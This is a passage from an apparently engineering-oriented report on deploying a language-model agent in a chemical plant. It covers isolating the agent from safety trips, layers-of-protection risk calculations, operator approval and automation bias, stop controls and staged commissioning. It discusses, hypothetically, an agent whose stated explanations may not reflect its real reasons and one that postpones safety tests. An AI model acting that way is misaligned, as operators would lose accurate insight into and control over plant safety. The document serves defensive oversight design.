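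The agent may read data from the safety system, such as which trips are active, but must not write to it. The agent should be unable to change a trip limit, bypass or reset a trip, or load new software. The safest arrangement is to give the agent no network route to those functions.

Shared data is easier to overlook than shared sensors. A level trip with its own sensor can still depend on a liquid density stored in a plant database. If the agent updates that database, one wrong density could cause false level readings in both the level loop and the trip. The safety system should keep its own copies of such values, and people should change them through a procedure that does not involve the agent. An agent that schedules maintenance could also postpone the test that would have revealed a stuck shutdown valve.

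An agent can also weaken protection by changing process conditions. IEC gives the example of material that plugs relief valves and might also plug the safety system's sensors. An agent that lowers a line's temperature to save energy could cause such deposits. If an agent raises the feed rate above what engineers assumed, the relief valve could be too small. The agent's permitted range should stay within the conditions for which engineers designed the trip and the relief valve.

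A backup of the same kind, such as a second copy of the same language model, adds little protection against a fault that both share. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, warns that a control system's hot standby, a second controller ready to take over from the first, does not count as redundancy.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety instrumented function is one complete protective action, such as closing the feed valve when the reactor gets too hot. Its safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable the function must be. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives two sets of ranges for SILs, and which set applies depends on how often the function has to act (its demand rate).

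| Level | Probability of failure when needed, if demands come less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands come once a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the sensor, logic and valve together, so using a controller certified for SIL 3 does not by itself mean the trip meets SIL 3.

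These probabilities work well for parts that break at random, but software does not wear out. A software mistake is a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and remains until someone changes the design. IEC notes that engineers usually cannot quantify this kind of reliability, so the standards regulate how people develop the software.

IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, requires developers to specify the software, design it, divide it into modules, and test the result against each of those stages. As Lundteigen explains, it favours strongly typed languages and certified tools, and discourages features that are hard to verify, such as recursion and pointers. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, it also calls for systematic analysis of error-prone parts of the language. One ABB controller does not allow loops in safety programs written in Structured Text.

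### Why a language model does not fit the usual proof

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, according to Lundteigen. The standard calls for a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The short coolant interlock in the previous section can meet all four criteria, because an engineer can read every line and prove that the feed closes when it should. A language model's behaviour comes from its training data and billions of numbers that nobody can review in this way, and the model may give different answers to the same readings.

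Testing cannot easily replace that proof. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of less than one failure in 100 demands would take about 300 independent tests without a failure, and the count would restart whenever the supplier changed the model. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that continuous improvement creates the same problem by moving a model away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

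In the 1980s, engineers raised similar objections to programmable controllers. They trusted relays, whose wiring they could inspect, and worried that software faults would stay hidden for years. As Lundteigen recounts, the industry responded with better development methods and, in 1998, with the first edition of IEC 61508. Some forms of AI may gain acceptance in the same way. A small network with three inputs is a much better candidate than a language model, because engineers can bound its output over the whole operating range. Restricting a language model that severely would remove the generality that makes it useful.

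### Where the standards on AI stand

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, sorts AI into technology classes and usage levels. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards, while class II needs additional methods. Nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods for class III, which probably includes large language models.

The usage level describes what the AI does. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, and at level D it has no effect on the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a level D design, in which AI helps operators understand how leaking hydrogen spreads while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI.

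Level D is the right aim for a plant agent too, but separate wiring is not enough to achieve it. If the plant counts the operator's response as a layer of protection, and the operator depends on the AI to know what is happening, the AI affects that layer.

A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to BSI, the UK standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* (2024) will contain the requirements, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026) will contain examples. Comments on a draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, and the specification was still under development in October.

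IEC 61508 is also changing. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. BSI's draft of Part 1 says the standard covers class I alone and class II in combination with TS 22440. The draft scope of the software part, also from BSI, includes class III but leaves the details to the ISO/IEC documents. IEC's list of changes to that part includes new requirements for regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change. None of these changes yet gives plants a recognised way to use a language model within a trip function.

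### The agent as a new cause of upsets

Keeping the agent out of the trip does not stop it from making the trip necessary. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 suggests reviewing changes to the control system for their effect on the kind and frequency of demands, according to the extracts on Scribd. A plant that adds an agent should therefore reopen its hazard study and enter at least six new causes:

| Failure of the agent | Example at the cooled reactor | What the team should establish |
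|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Raises the feed although deposits have reduced the cooling | The worst upset that any permitted setpoint can cause |
| Right action too late | Cuts the feed after a runaway has begun | The agent's slowest response, compared with the time available |
| No action | Leaves the feed alone while the coolant valve reaches its limit | Whether an alarm still sounds without the agent |
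| Oscillating actions | Raises and lowers the feed until the temperature swings | How long the plant takes to settle between changes |
| Stale data | Acts on a 20-minute-old temperature after a data link freezes | The maximum age of each reading |
| Loss of service | Stops responding while the reactor runs at raised production | Whether the last setpoints are safe to hold |

An agent that fails to act, or acts late, creates new risk only where people or other controls have come to depend on it. If operators used to watch the coolant valve and no longer do, the agent's failure to act has become a hazard. One remote model may also supervise several units, so a loss of service can affect them all at once. In that case, the team should ask whether the operators on shift could run every unit without the model.

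### A layers-of-protection calculation

Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an upset gets past every safeguard. For each cause, engineers multiply the frequency $f$ of the upset by the probability $p_i$ that each layer fails:

$$F = f \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

They then add up the results for all causes. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, or if each probability already assumes that the earlier layers have failed.

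The figures below are illustrative. They match the typical values in Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, and AIChE's *Identifying Independent Protection Layers* uses the same value for the relief valve.

| Item | Illustrative figure | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets from a failed control loop | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Operator fails to respond to an alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
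| Safety function fails | 0.01 | 0.01 for SIL 2 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 in clean service; 0.00001 to 0.1 in the literature |
| Upsets caused by the agent | 1 a year | No established value |

The relief valve value may be too optimistic for a reactor whose contents leave deposits, because it assumes clean service. The control-loop figure is close to a limit in IEC 61511, under which engineers may not assume fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour (about 0.09 a year) for an ordinary control system.

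The nearest comparison for the agent is human error. Purdue University assumes that a person with a daily opportunity to make an error will make it once a year. An agent with checks every two hours has far more opportunities, so it must be right almost every time to cause only one upset a year.

Before the agent arrives, the calculation gives one accident in a million years:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}\ \text{a year}$$

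Suppose the agent then causes one upset a year, and the operator relies on the agent's display. If the agent has misread the reactor, its display will probably mislead the operator as well, so the operator's response earns no credit and its failure probability becomes 1:

$$1 \times 1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}\ \text{a year}$$

That is one accident in 10,000 years, a hundred times the original risk. The tenfold increase in upsets multiplies the risk by 10, and losing the operator credit multiplies it by 10 again. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) applies the same rule to a vessel whose level control fails. The high-level alarm uses the failed control loop, so it gets no credit.

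The safety function now has to act about once a year instead of once a century, which moves it into the right-hand column of the SIL table. If engineers test a simple function every $\tau$ years and it develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate $\lambda$, its average probability of failure is roughly

$$p \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

With a yearly test and $p$ = 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.02 a year, or about $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$ an hour. That rate is only SIL 1 in the right-hand column, even though the equipment is the same.

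### Measures that restore the target

The operator can regain the credit if the alarm and display use separate sensors and bypass the agent. Purdue University also requires a continuously staffed alarm location, a procedure, training and about 20 minutes to respond. A plant with a reaction as fast as the one at T2 Laboratories could not claim the credit even without an agent.

A plant also cannot count an operator as two independent layers of protection if the same person approves the agent's action and later answers the alarm it causes. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), some companies give operators no credit because human error is hard to measure.

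The next table includes the original upsets as well as those that the agent causes:

| Arrangement | Accidents a year from the agent's upsets | Accidents a year from other upsets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Agent, and operator relies on its display | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 1 in 9,100 years |
| Agent, with a separate alarm and display | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 1 in 91,000 years |
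| Separate alarm and display, and agent limited to 0.1 upsets a year | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 in 500,000 years |
| All of these, and a safety function that fails 1 time in 200 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

Undoing both changes still leaves twice the original risk. The plant had already used up its whole risk allowance before it added the agent, so it also has to improve something else, such as the safety function in the last row.

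Improving the safety function alone would be an unrealistic way to offset the agent's effect on risk. The function would have to fail less than once in 11,000 demands, which is SIL 4. IEC advises the process industry to avoid SIL 4 functions where it reasonably can, because they are so hard to keep at that standard. Adding a second, identical trip would not square the probability of failure, because the same fault could disable both.

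To limit the agent to 0.1 upsets a year, engineers can narrow its setpoint range until no permitted value can bring the reactor near a trip. They have to test this at the lowest cooling they expect, not with a clean jacket. A pre-execution check may also help, but engineers should not count it as a separate layer in the risk calculation if it uses the agent's data or plant model. An ordinary control function that qualifies as a layer can reduce the risk by a factor of 10 at most.

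Sometimes a change to the equipment removes the hazard altogether. In Beedle's example, the analysis seemed to call for a SIL 2 trip to protect the vessel from overpressure, but with a smaller impeller the feed pump could not burst the vessel. At the reactor, a restriction in the feed pipe could similarly limit the flow of reactant to what the fouled jacket can cool, whatever the setpoint.

### How far to trust the numbers

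The calculated risk depends heavily on the assumptions. Beedle calculated the frequency of the same accident under five sets of assumptions, and the strictest set gave a frequency 4,000 times that of the most lenient. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven industrial studies in detail. Most used some data that were unsuitable or very uncertain, and some treated related failures inconsistently. Only one tested how changing an input affected the result.

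The hundredfold increase is more dependable than either of the frequencies it compares, because the values for the safety function and the relief valve cancel out. It depends only on the number of agent-caused upsets and the operator's credit, so engineers should vary those two first. With no operator credit, 0.1, 1 or 10 agent-caused upsets a year would lead to one accident in 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 years, respectively.

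### Whether a good agent can earn credit

An agent may also prevent upsets, and a fair calculation should eventually include that, for example by lowering the assumed frequency of upsets. Suppose a plant averaged two upsets a year before it installed an agent and had three in total over the next five years. If the agent had made no difference, the chance of three or fewer would be about 1%, so the improvement is probably real, provided nothing else changed. But three events are too few to give a precise rate, and the true figure could still be as high as 1.6 a year at 95% confidence. A cautious engineer would therefore claim only a small reduction.

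Showing that an agent causes fewer than 0.1 upsets a year takes a much longer record, about 30 years of operation without the agent causing one. The ENEOS system's four years would support an upper limit of roughly 0.75 upsets a year, if "without problems" means that it caused none. Several plants could pool their records, but only if they use the same model, similar limits and a similar process.

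Counting the agent as a protection layer is harder. According to Process Improvement Institute, a layer must be independent of the accident's cause and of the other layers, capable of stopping the accident, maintained, and validated. An agent that reads the failed sensor does not qualify, and no agent can count as protection against its own mistakes. Demonstrating even the usual tenfold risk reduction would take about 30 real demands without a failure, which would take one plant about 300 years at a rate of one demand every 10 years.

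The record should include every upset the agent caused or appears to have stopped, and the model version in use at the time. Engineers also have to judge which disturbances would have settled without the agent. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests further evidence, such as the rate of unsafe actions and whether people can interrupt the agent. These measures can support a claim but do not give the probability that a layer will fail.

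Until a plant has such a record, it should count the agent's upsets in full and give it no credit for benefits. Similar caution applies to conventional controllers. Beedle believes control loops usually fail dangerously less often than once in ten years, but still advises against claiming a rate of once in a hundred years, because the plant would then have to build and manage the control system to the safety standard.

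## Giving human operators oversight they can exercise

In the risk calculation for the cooled reactor, the operator counted as a safeguard only if they had a separate alarm and display and enough time to respond. An operator described as a "human in the loop" may have none of these. The phrase also covers three different duties: approving each action, supervising an agent that acts alone, and taking over when the agent fails. Someone who does one of them well may be unable to do another.

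### Approving, supervising and taking over

At the reactor, the three duties require different things:

| What the person needs | Approving each action | Supervising an agent that acts alone | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposed change, the readings behind it, and the distance to each limit with and without it | What the agent has changed and why, plus readings that bypass the agent | The state of the reactor, the agent's last actions, and which loops are in manual |
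| Time | A few minutes per proposal, before conditions change | Regular free moments throughout the shift | Less than the reactor takes to reach a trip |
| Skill | Judging whether a feed setpoint suits the present cooling | Recognising a slow drift or a repeated mistake | Diagnosing the fault and running the reactor by hand |
| Authority | To reject a proposal | To pause the agent without asking anyone | To cut production or shut down |

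If the operator does nothing, a proposal awaiting approval is not applied to the reactor, but an agent that acts alone keeps acting until someone stops it. If the agent fails, the control loops keep holding their last setpoints, which may no longer be safe.

One operator may have all three duties on the same shift, for example approving operating mode changes while the agent adjusts the feed on its own. If the agent stops responding during an upset, the operator has to take over at the busiest moment.

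Even a simple check takes several steps. In the experiment behind *ATIM* (2026), participants in a simulated nuclear control room had to read a procedure, find the right system on the screen, look up a value and compare it with the one in the procedure. An operator who approves a new feed setpoint has to check several readings this way and then judge how they will change.

### Bainbridge's argument

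*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why these duties are hard, is about conventional computer control in process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the unusual faults. Automation then takes away the everyday practice that would have prepared the operator for those faults.

Automation first weakens operators' manual skills. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so after years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Taking over from the automation also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

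Operators also forget what they know about the plant if they rarely use it. Bainbridge feared that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that later operators would never acquire them. ENEOS may face this problem because its program has officially controlled the two valves since 2023, so operators hired since then may have had little practice in moving them.

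A person who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. The emergency at T2 Laboratories lasted about ten minutes, less time than those operators took to prepare.

Human attention also limits oversight. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

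Finally, a company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". A language-model agent is slightly easier to check because its actions are minutes apart and it gives reasons in words, but the operator still cannot repeat a six-hour simulation in their head.

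Automation can also hide the fault that the operator is supposed to notice. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists ways automation can fail even when every part of it works. It may keep operating toward its normal goals without detecting that equipment has failed, or two automatic systems may work against each other. The fouled reactor is a simpler case, since its temperature stays normal until the coolant valve is fully open.

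### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

The closest experimental test uses a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students with an average age of 25, and analysed the results of 87. They compared four groups. The first had a basic alarm system, the second also had a filter for non-critical alarms, and the third had the filter and on-screen procedures. The fourth had all of this and an AI adviser. The adviser, which was not a language model, detected faults early and displayed a short list of steps that suited the current situation.

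Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. The third was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator made the repair. The table compares the group with the AI adviser with the group that had everything else:

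| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with many alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | No clear difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter with AI | Shorter with AI | Not applicable |
| Accuracy of the adjustment | No clear difference | Better with AI | No clear difference |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No clear difference |
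| Outcome for the plant | No clear difference | Better with AI | No clear difference |

The adviser helped with the two easier faults but showed no clear benefit with the hardest, where operators need help most. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 participants on the same simulator. Those with the AI adviser acted and recovered faster and reported a lower workload, but the plant ended up in nearly the same condition in both groups. Eye tracking showed that participants with the adviser looked more at its suggestion and less at the procedure. They also had lower situation awareness, meaning a weaker grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. The abstract reports an increase in situation awareness, but the detailed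 results and the introduction both point to a reduction.

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports further signs of lower mental effort. Among 41 participants, those with the adviser had pupils 5–9% smaller than those without it, but pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. The three papers come from the same experimental programme and probably share participants, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

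Less effort and awareness may do no harm while the AI's advice is right. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so the results do not show how the students would have responded to wrong ones.

The experiments support only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected people who follow advice to react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, but the students with advice reacted faster. This is not quite a fair test of her claim, because students may not be able to work out the steps at all. The scenarios also lasted only 15 to 18 minutes, far too short to measure how skills fade over years.

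Experienced operators might also behave differently from students. Researchers could check this the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, by running three large experiments with novices and then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. There is less evidence from working plants. At a TotalEnergies refinery, a Honeywell system that predicts steam disturbances gave about 18 minutes of warning on average, and operators had acted on at least two of its alerts, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*. Two alerts are too few to show whether operators can tell good alerts from bad ones.

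### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. It takes two forms. An operator may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the automation did not flag it. Most measurements come from medicine, and they mostly concern people following wrong advice.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews controlled studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw automated advice and could then change their answer. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of about 7% among pathologists. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, though it may have made them more severe. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on an identification task and found rates of about 4% and 9%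 for the two groups.

These rates probably understate the risk for someone who approves an agent's proposals. The participants made their own judgement before seeing the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the proposal first. For a rare and serious decision, such as a change of operating mode, a plant could ask operators to enter their own choice before seeing the agent's. That would take too long for routine adjustments.

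Bad AI advice can also hurt performance more than good advice helps it. In one large study that Stein cites, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a similar imbalance among 450 nursing students and 12 nurses who monitored patients remotely. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50–60%, but their performance fell by more than 100% when the AI was most wrong, even though they could see data that contradicted the prediction.

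People are also poor judges of how they will react. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then shut one down in a simulator when they received such an alert. Asking plant operators whether they would reject a bad proposal therefore reveals little about what they will do.

There is reason to expect less automation bias from plant operators than from many of the people tested for it. Of 13 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of bias. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the result and an incentive to finish quickly. But an operator with 100 proposals to approve also has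 an incentive to finish quickly.

### How much review fits into a shift

Suppose the agent sends a proposal every five minutes. That makes 144 in a 12-hour shift, and at two minutes each, the operator spends 4.8 hours reviewing them, or 40% of the shift. If a share $h$ of the $N$ proposals is harmful and the operator catches a share $c$ of those, the number that pass is

$$N\,h\,(1-c) = 144 \times 0.01 \times (1-0.7) \approx 0.43$$

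At least one harmful action would get through in about a third of shifts. With two shifts a day, about 315 harmful actions would get through each year. The 1% and the 70% are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured the 70% figure in a control room.

To compare other arrangements, assume that 24 of the 144 proposals are serious, such as a large change in feed, and the rest are small adjustments within narrow limits. Also assume that 1% of the proposals in each group are harmful, and that an automatic check, where there is one, stops 80% of the harmful ones.

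| Arrangement | Proposals reviewed per shift | Review time | Serious harmful actions that pass | Minor harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reviews everything | 144 | 4.8 hours | 0.072 | 0.36 |
| Agent makes a third as many proposals | 48 | 1.6 hours | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| Operator reviews only serious proposals | 24 | 0.8 hours | 0.072 | 1.2 |
| Automatic check, then operator reviews everything | 143 | 4.8 hours | 0.014 | 0.072 |
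| Automatic check, then operator reviews only serious proposals | 24 | 0.8 hours | 0.014 | 0.24 |

Cutting the number of proposals reduces harm only if it also cuts the number of harmful ones. An agent that merely stops asking the operator to confirm "no change" saves time, but the same 1.44 harmful proposals remain, now among 48 instead of 144.

Reviewing only serious proposals frees four hours of the operator's time, but does not by itself stop more of the serious errors. If the operator spends some of that time reviewing each serious proposal for five minutes, and therefore catches 90% of the harmful ones, the number that pass falls from 0.072 to 0.024. More minor errors reach the plant, however, and engineers have to make sure that they stay minor even in combination, because several permitted actions together caused a trip in Alhazmi's simulation.

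The automatic check has the best result in the table, but it may make the operator's task harder. The errors it misses are likely to be less obvious, and the operator would see one only every three or four shifts. If the operator's catch rate fell to 40% as a result, the number of harmful actions that get through would be double the figure in the table.

A second reviewer would help less than if the two people's mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, two people who each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 9%. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that the other has checked. In related experiments, people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, and merely having to follow a procedure was less effective.

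Even the last arrangement lets through about ten serious harmful actions a year. The safest arrangements in the risk calculation allowed the agent to cause 0.1 upsets a year. If every serious harmful action caused an upset, human review could hold the agent to that rate only if the harmful share of its proposals fell from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

### Displays, explanations and alarms

An operator asked to approve a number such as "feed setpoint 4.2" has little basis for judging it. A better display shows the reactor's temperature, its trip limit and two forecasts, one with the change and one without. For a trip at 175 °C, it might show a predicted peak of 172 °C with the change and 168 °C without it. It should also show how much further the controllers can adjust the process. A temperature of 165 °C is much less reassuring when the coolant valve is 95% open than when it is half open.

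The forecast may share the agent's errors, so the display should also plot earlier forecasts against what happened. There is little direct evidence on how well any of this works. Cho and Lee (2026) note in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that researchers have built accurate diagnostic models but seldom discussed how to present the results to operators.

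An AI system can also show operators several plans instead of one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that gives power-grid operators a set of plans for relieving congestion and leaves the choice to them. Having a choice may encourage operators to think about how the plans differ, but it takes longer, and all the plans could share one wrong assumption.

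A language model's explanations of its actions are less useful as a safeguard than they seem. The model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its choice. It might attribute a feed cut to a rising temperature when the wording of an earlier log entry had more influence. A convincing explanation therefore shows the operator that the action can be justified, but not why the model chose it.

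Explanations also don't reliably help people catch errors. In the study of biased medical advice, clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level without explanations and 9.1 points below it with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the simulated chemical plant, participants who found the AI easier to understand tended to have better situation awareness, but this is only a correlation, and they may have understood the plant better to begin with.

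A safer design separates the evidence from the model's explanation of it. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about control logic at two gas power plants. In an early prototype, a model reconstructed the logic from 6,979 pages of printed diagrams, and only about half of the connections it reported were correct. The team then learned that the engineers' software could export the logic directly. Ordinary software now retrieves the evidence, and the language model interprets the question and explains the result. An agent's display could similarly take its readings and limits directly from the control system and show the model's reasons separately.

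Rejecting a proposal should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Requiring a written reason for rejection when approval takes one click encourages operators to approve. The plant could ask for the reason after the shift instead.

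Operators must also divide their attention between the agent's messages and the plant's alarms. In the hardest scenario that Amazu and colleagues tested, participants with filtered alarms failed less often and kept the reactor under control for longer than participants with neither filtering nor AI. The AI adviser did not clearly help in that scenario. The researchers ran 31 tests comparing the filtered-alarm group with the group that had neither, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The longer control time is the stronger of the two results. On this evidence, a plant with too many alarms should fix them before it adds an agent.

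### Practice and a stop control

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Twenty minutes in a 12-hour shift would take up less than 3% of the agent's operating time, a small loss for keeping people able to replace it. Where manual control would be dangerous, or where the agent handles only rare faults, operators need a simulator instead. A simple simulator is enough to teach them how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly.

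Operators need more practice as the agent improves, because a reliable agent gives them fewer occasions to step in. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators of new reactors may perform few manual actions in routine operation and will rely entirely on their displays to detect abnormal conditions. A company that expects an agent to reduce its training budget has probably underestimated what training will cost.

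Operators should practice with an agent that sometimes makes wrong proposals. Stein reports that aviation training works better when pilots experience deliberate automation failures than when they are only told that failures are possible. The same sessions can measure the share of wrong proposals that operators catch, replacing the assumed 70%. If operators catch 21 of 30, the true rate is probably between 51% and 85%. The wrong proposals should be confined to a simulator, because Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system that is deliberately made to fail during real work.

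Some failures happen too fast for operators to handle, however much they practise. For these, Bainbridge recommends an automatic response. If no reliable one is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the company should not build the process. For slower failures, well-practised first steps can give operators more time. At the reactor, the operator might cut the feed immediately and look for the cause afterwards.

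Operators also need a stop control whose effect they know before they press it. At the reactor, it should remove the agent's permission to write to the controls and delete any commands still waiting. The screen should then confirm that the agent has stopped and show which setpoints are in force. The stop control has to work even if the agent or its network connection has failed. Engineers also have to define in advance the fallback the plant follows if the agent is stopped partway through a sequence, for instance after it has raised the feed but before it has lowered the temperature setpoint.

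This control must look different from the emergency shutdown button, because stopping the agent does not stop the reaction. An operator who confuses the two could let a runaway reaction develop, or shut down a plant that is running safely when only the agent needed stopping.

Operators can use a stop control too little or too much. ENEOS operators phoned to ask whether they were allowed to stop the program. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. A record of every stop and the reason for it would show both problems, as long as nobody uses it to punish operators for stopping the agent.

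### Whether routine approval is worth the effort

Laurynas Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, argues that people must be able to stop when a decision needs thought, but should not have to stop at every small step of an agent's work. He describes several software agents that got stuck in loops when each intermediate result had to be perfect, and made progress once they could fix mistakes later. This applies only partly to a plant, where engineers cannot reverse a chemical reaction the way they can correct faulty code.

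Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid lowered performance because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. An approval step can also make a plant look safer than it is, because the record will show that a qualified person authorized every action even if that person had no realistic chance of noticing an error.

In a June 2026 paper in *Applied Sciences*, Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski report a survey of 117 people in industry, 47% of whom said that human oversight is irreplaceable. They used this result to justify a system in which no machine moves without a person's documented approval. The survey measures what employees believe, which matters for whether they will accept an agent, but not how many errors their oversight would catch.

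Graul and colleagues also timed the system in two laboratory demonstrations. A maintenance task took 14.9 seconds, of which the software used 1.7, leaving about 13 for approval. A scheduling task took 62 seconds, of which the software used about 15, leaving about 47 for approval. Each figure comes from a single scripted run. An operator might be able to confirm a simple command in 13 seconds, but could hardly check in that time whether a reactor has enough cooling for a higher feed rate.

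Imperfect review still prevents harm, which is the best reply to the critics. In the example above, an operator who catches 70% of harmful proposals reduces the number that get through from 1.44 to 0.43 per shift. Operators also know things that the agent's data may lack, such as that a crew is about to work on the coolant pump. During a trial, the proposals they reject show engineers where the agent goes wrong, and ENEOS could learn this from its six months of recommendations. Some laws also require human oversight, whatever its measured benefit.

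This reply is convincing for trials and for actions that are rare, serious and slow enough to examine. It is much weaker for 144 small adjustments a shift, where fixed limits and a supervisor with time to review trends would probably protect the plant better.

Suppose operators have approved 2,000 of an agent's proposals in a row, typically within four seconds. If 1% of the proposals were harmful, the operators approved about 20 harmful ones. If none were harmful, the agent may be good enough to work without approval. The approvals look the same in both cases, so the plant has to check its records of what happened after each action and test the same operators with wrong proposals in a simulator.

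## Commissioning the agent, running it and taking it out of service

A long run of approvals is a poor reason to give an agent more authority. Engineers need better conditions, and should write them down before the trial starts, when nobody yet has an interest in the agent passing. For the cooled reactor, they might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Stage | What is new | Condition for moving on |
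|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded faults | Real readings from past incidents and quiet weeks | First diagnosis right in every serious incident; no action in at least 95% of quiet periods |
| Simulation | The plant responds to the agent | No trip that conventional control would have avoided, and no loss of production |
| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers, network and operator screens | Every breakdown caused on purpose ends in the fallback, on time |
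| Running beside the plant without authority | Live data and changing weather | No proposal that engineers consider dangerous, over all four seasons |
| Limited authority on one unit | Real consequences | A year without an upset caused by the agent |
| Wider use | Other units and other agents | Each new unit repeats the stages from simulation onwards |

### From recorded faults to a running unit

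To test an agent by replay, engineers give it the readings from an old incident in the order they arrived, leave out the later report that names the cause, and compare the agent's diagnosis with that report. Replay takes little effort and needs no plant model, but the recorded readings do not change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent decides to cut the feed at minute 10 and the operators waited until minute 20, the readings after minute 10 do not show the effect of the earlier cut. Replay can therefore test whether the agent recognises a fault, but not whether it can complete a recovery.

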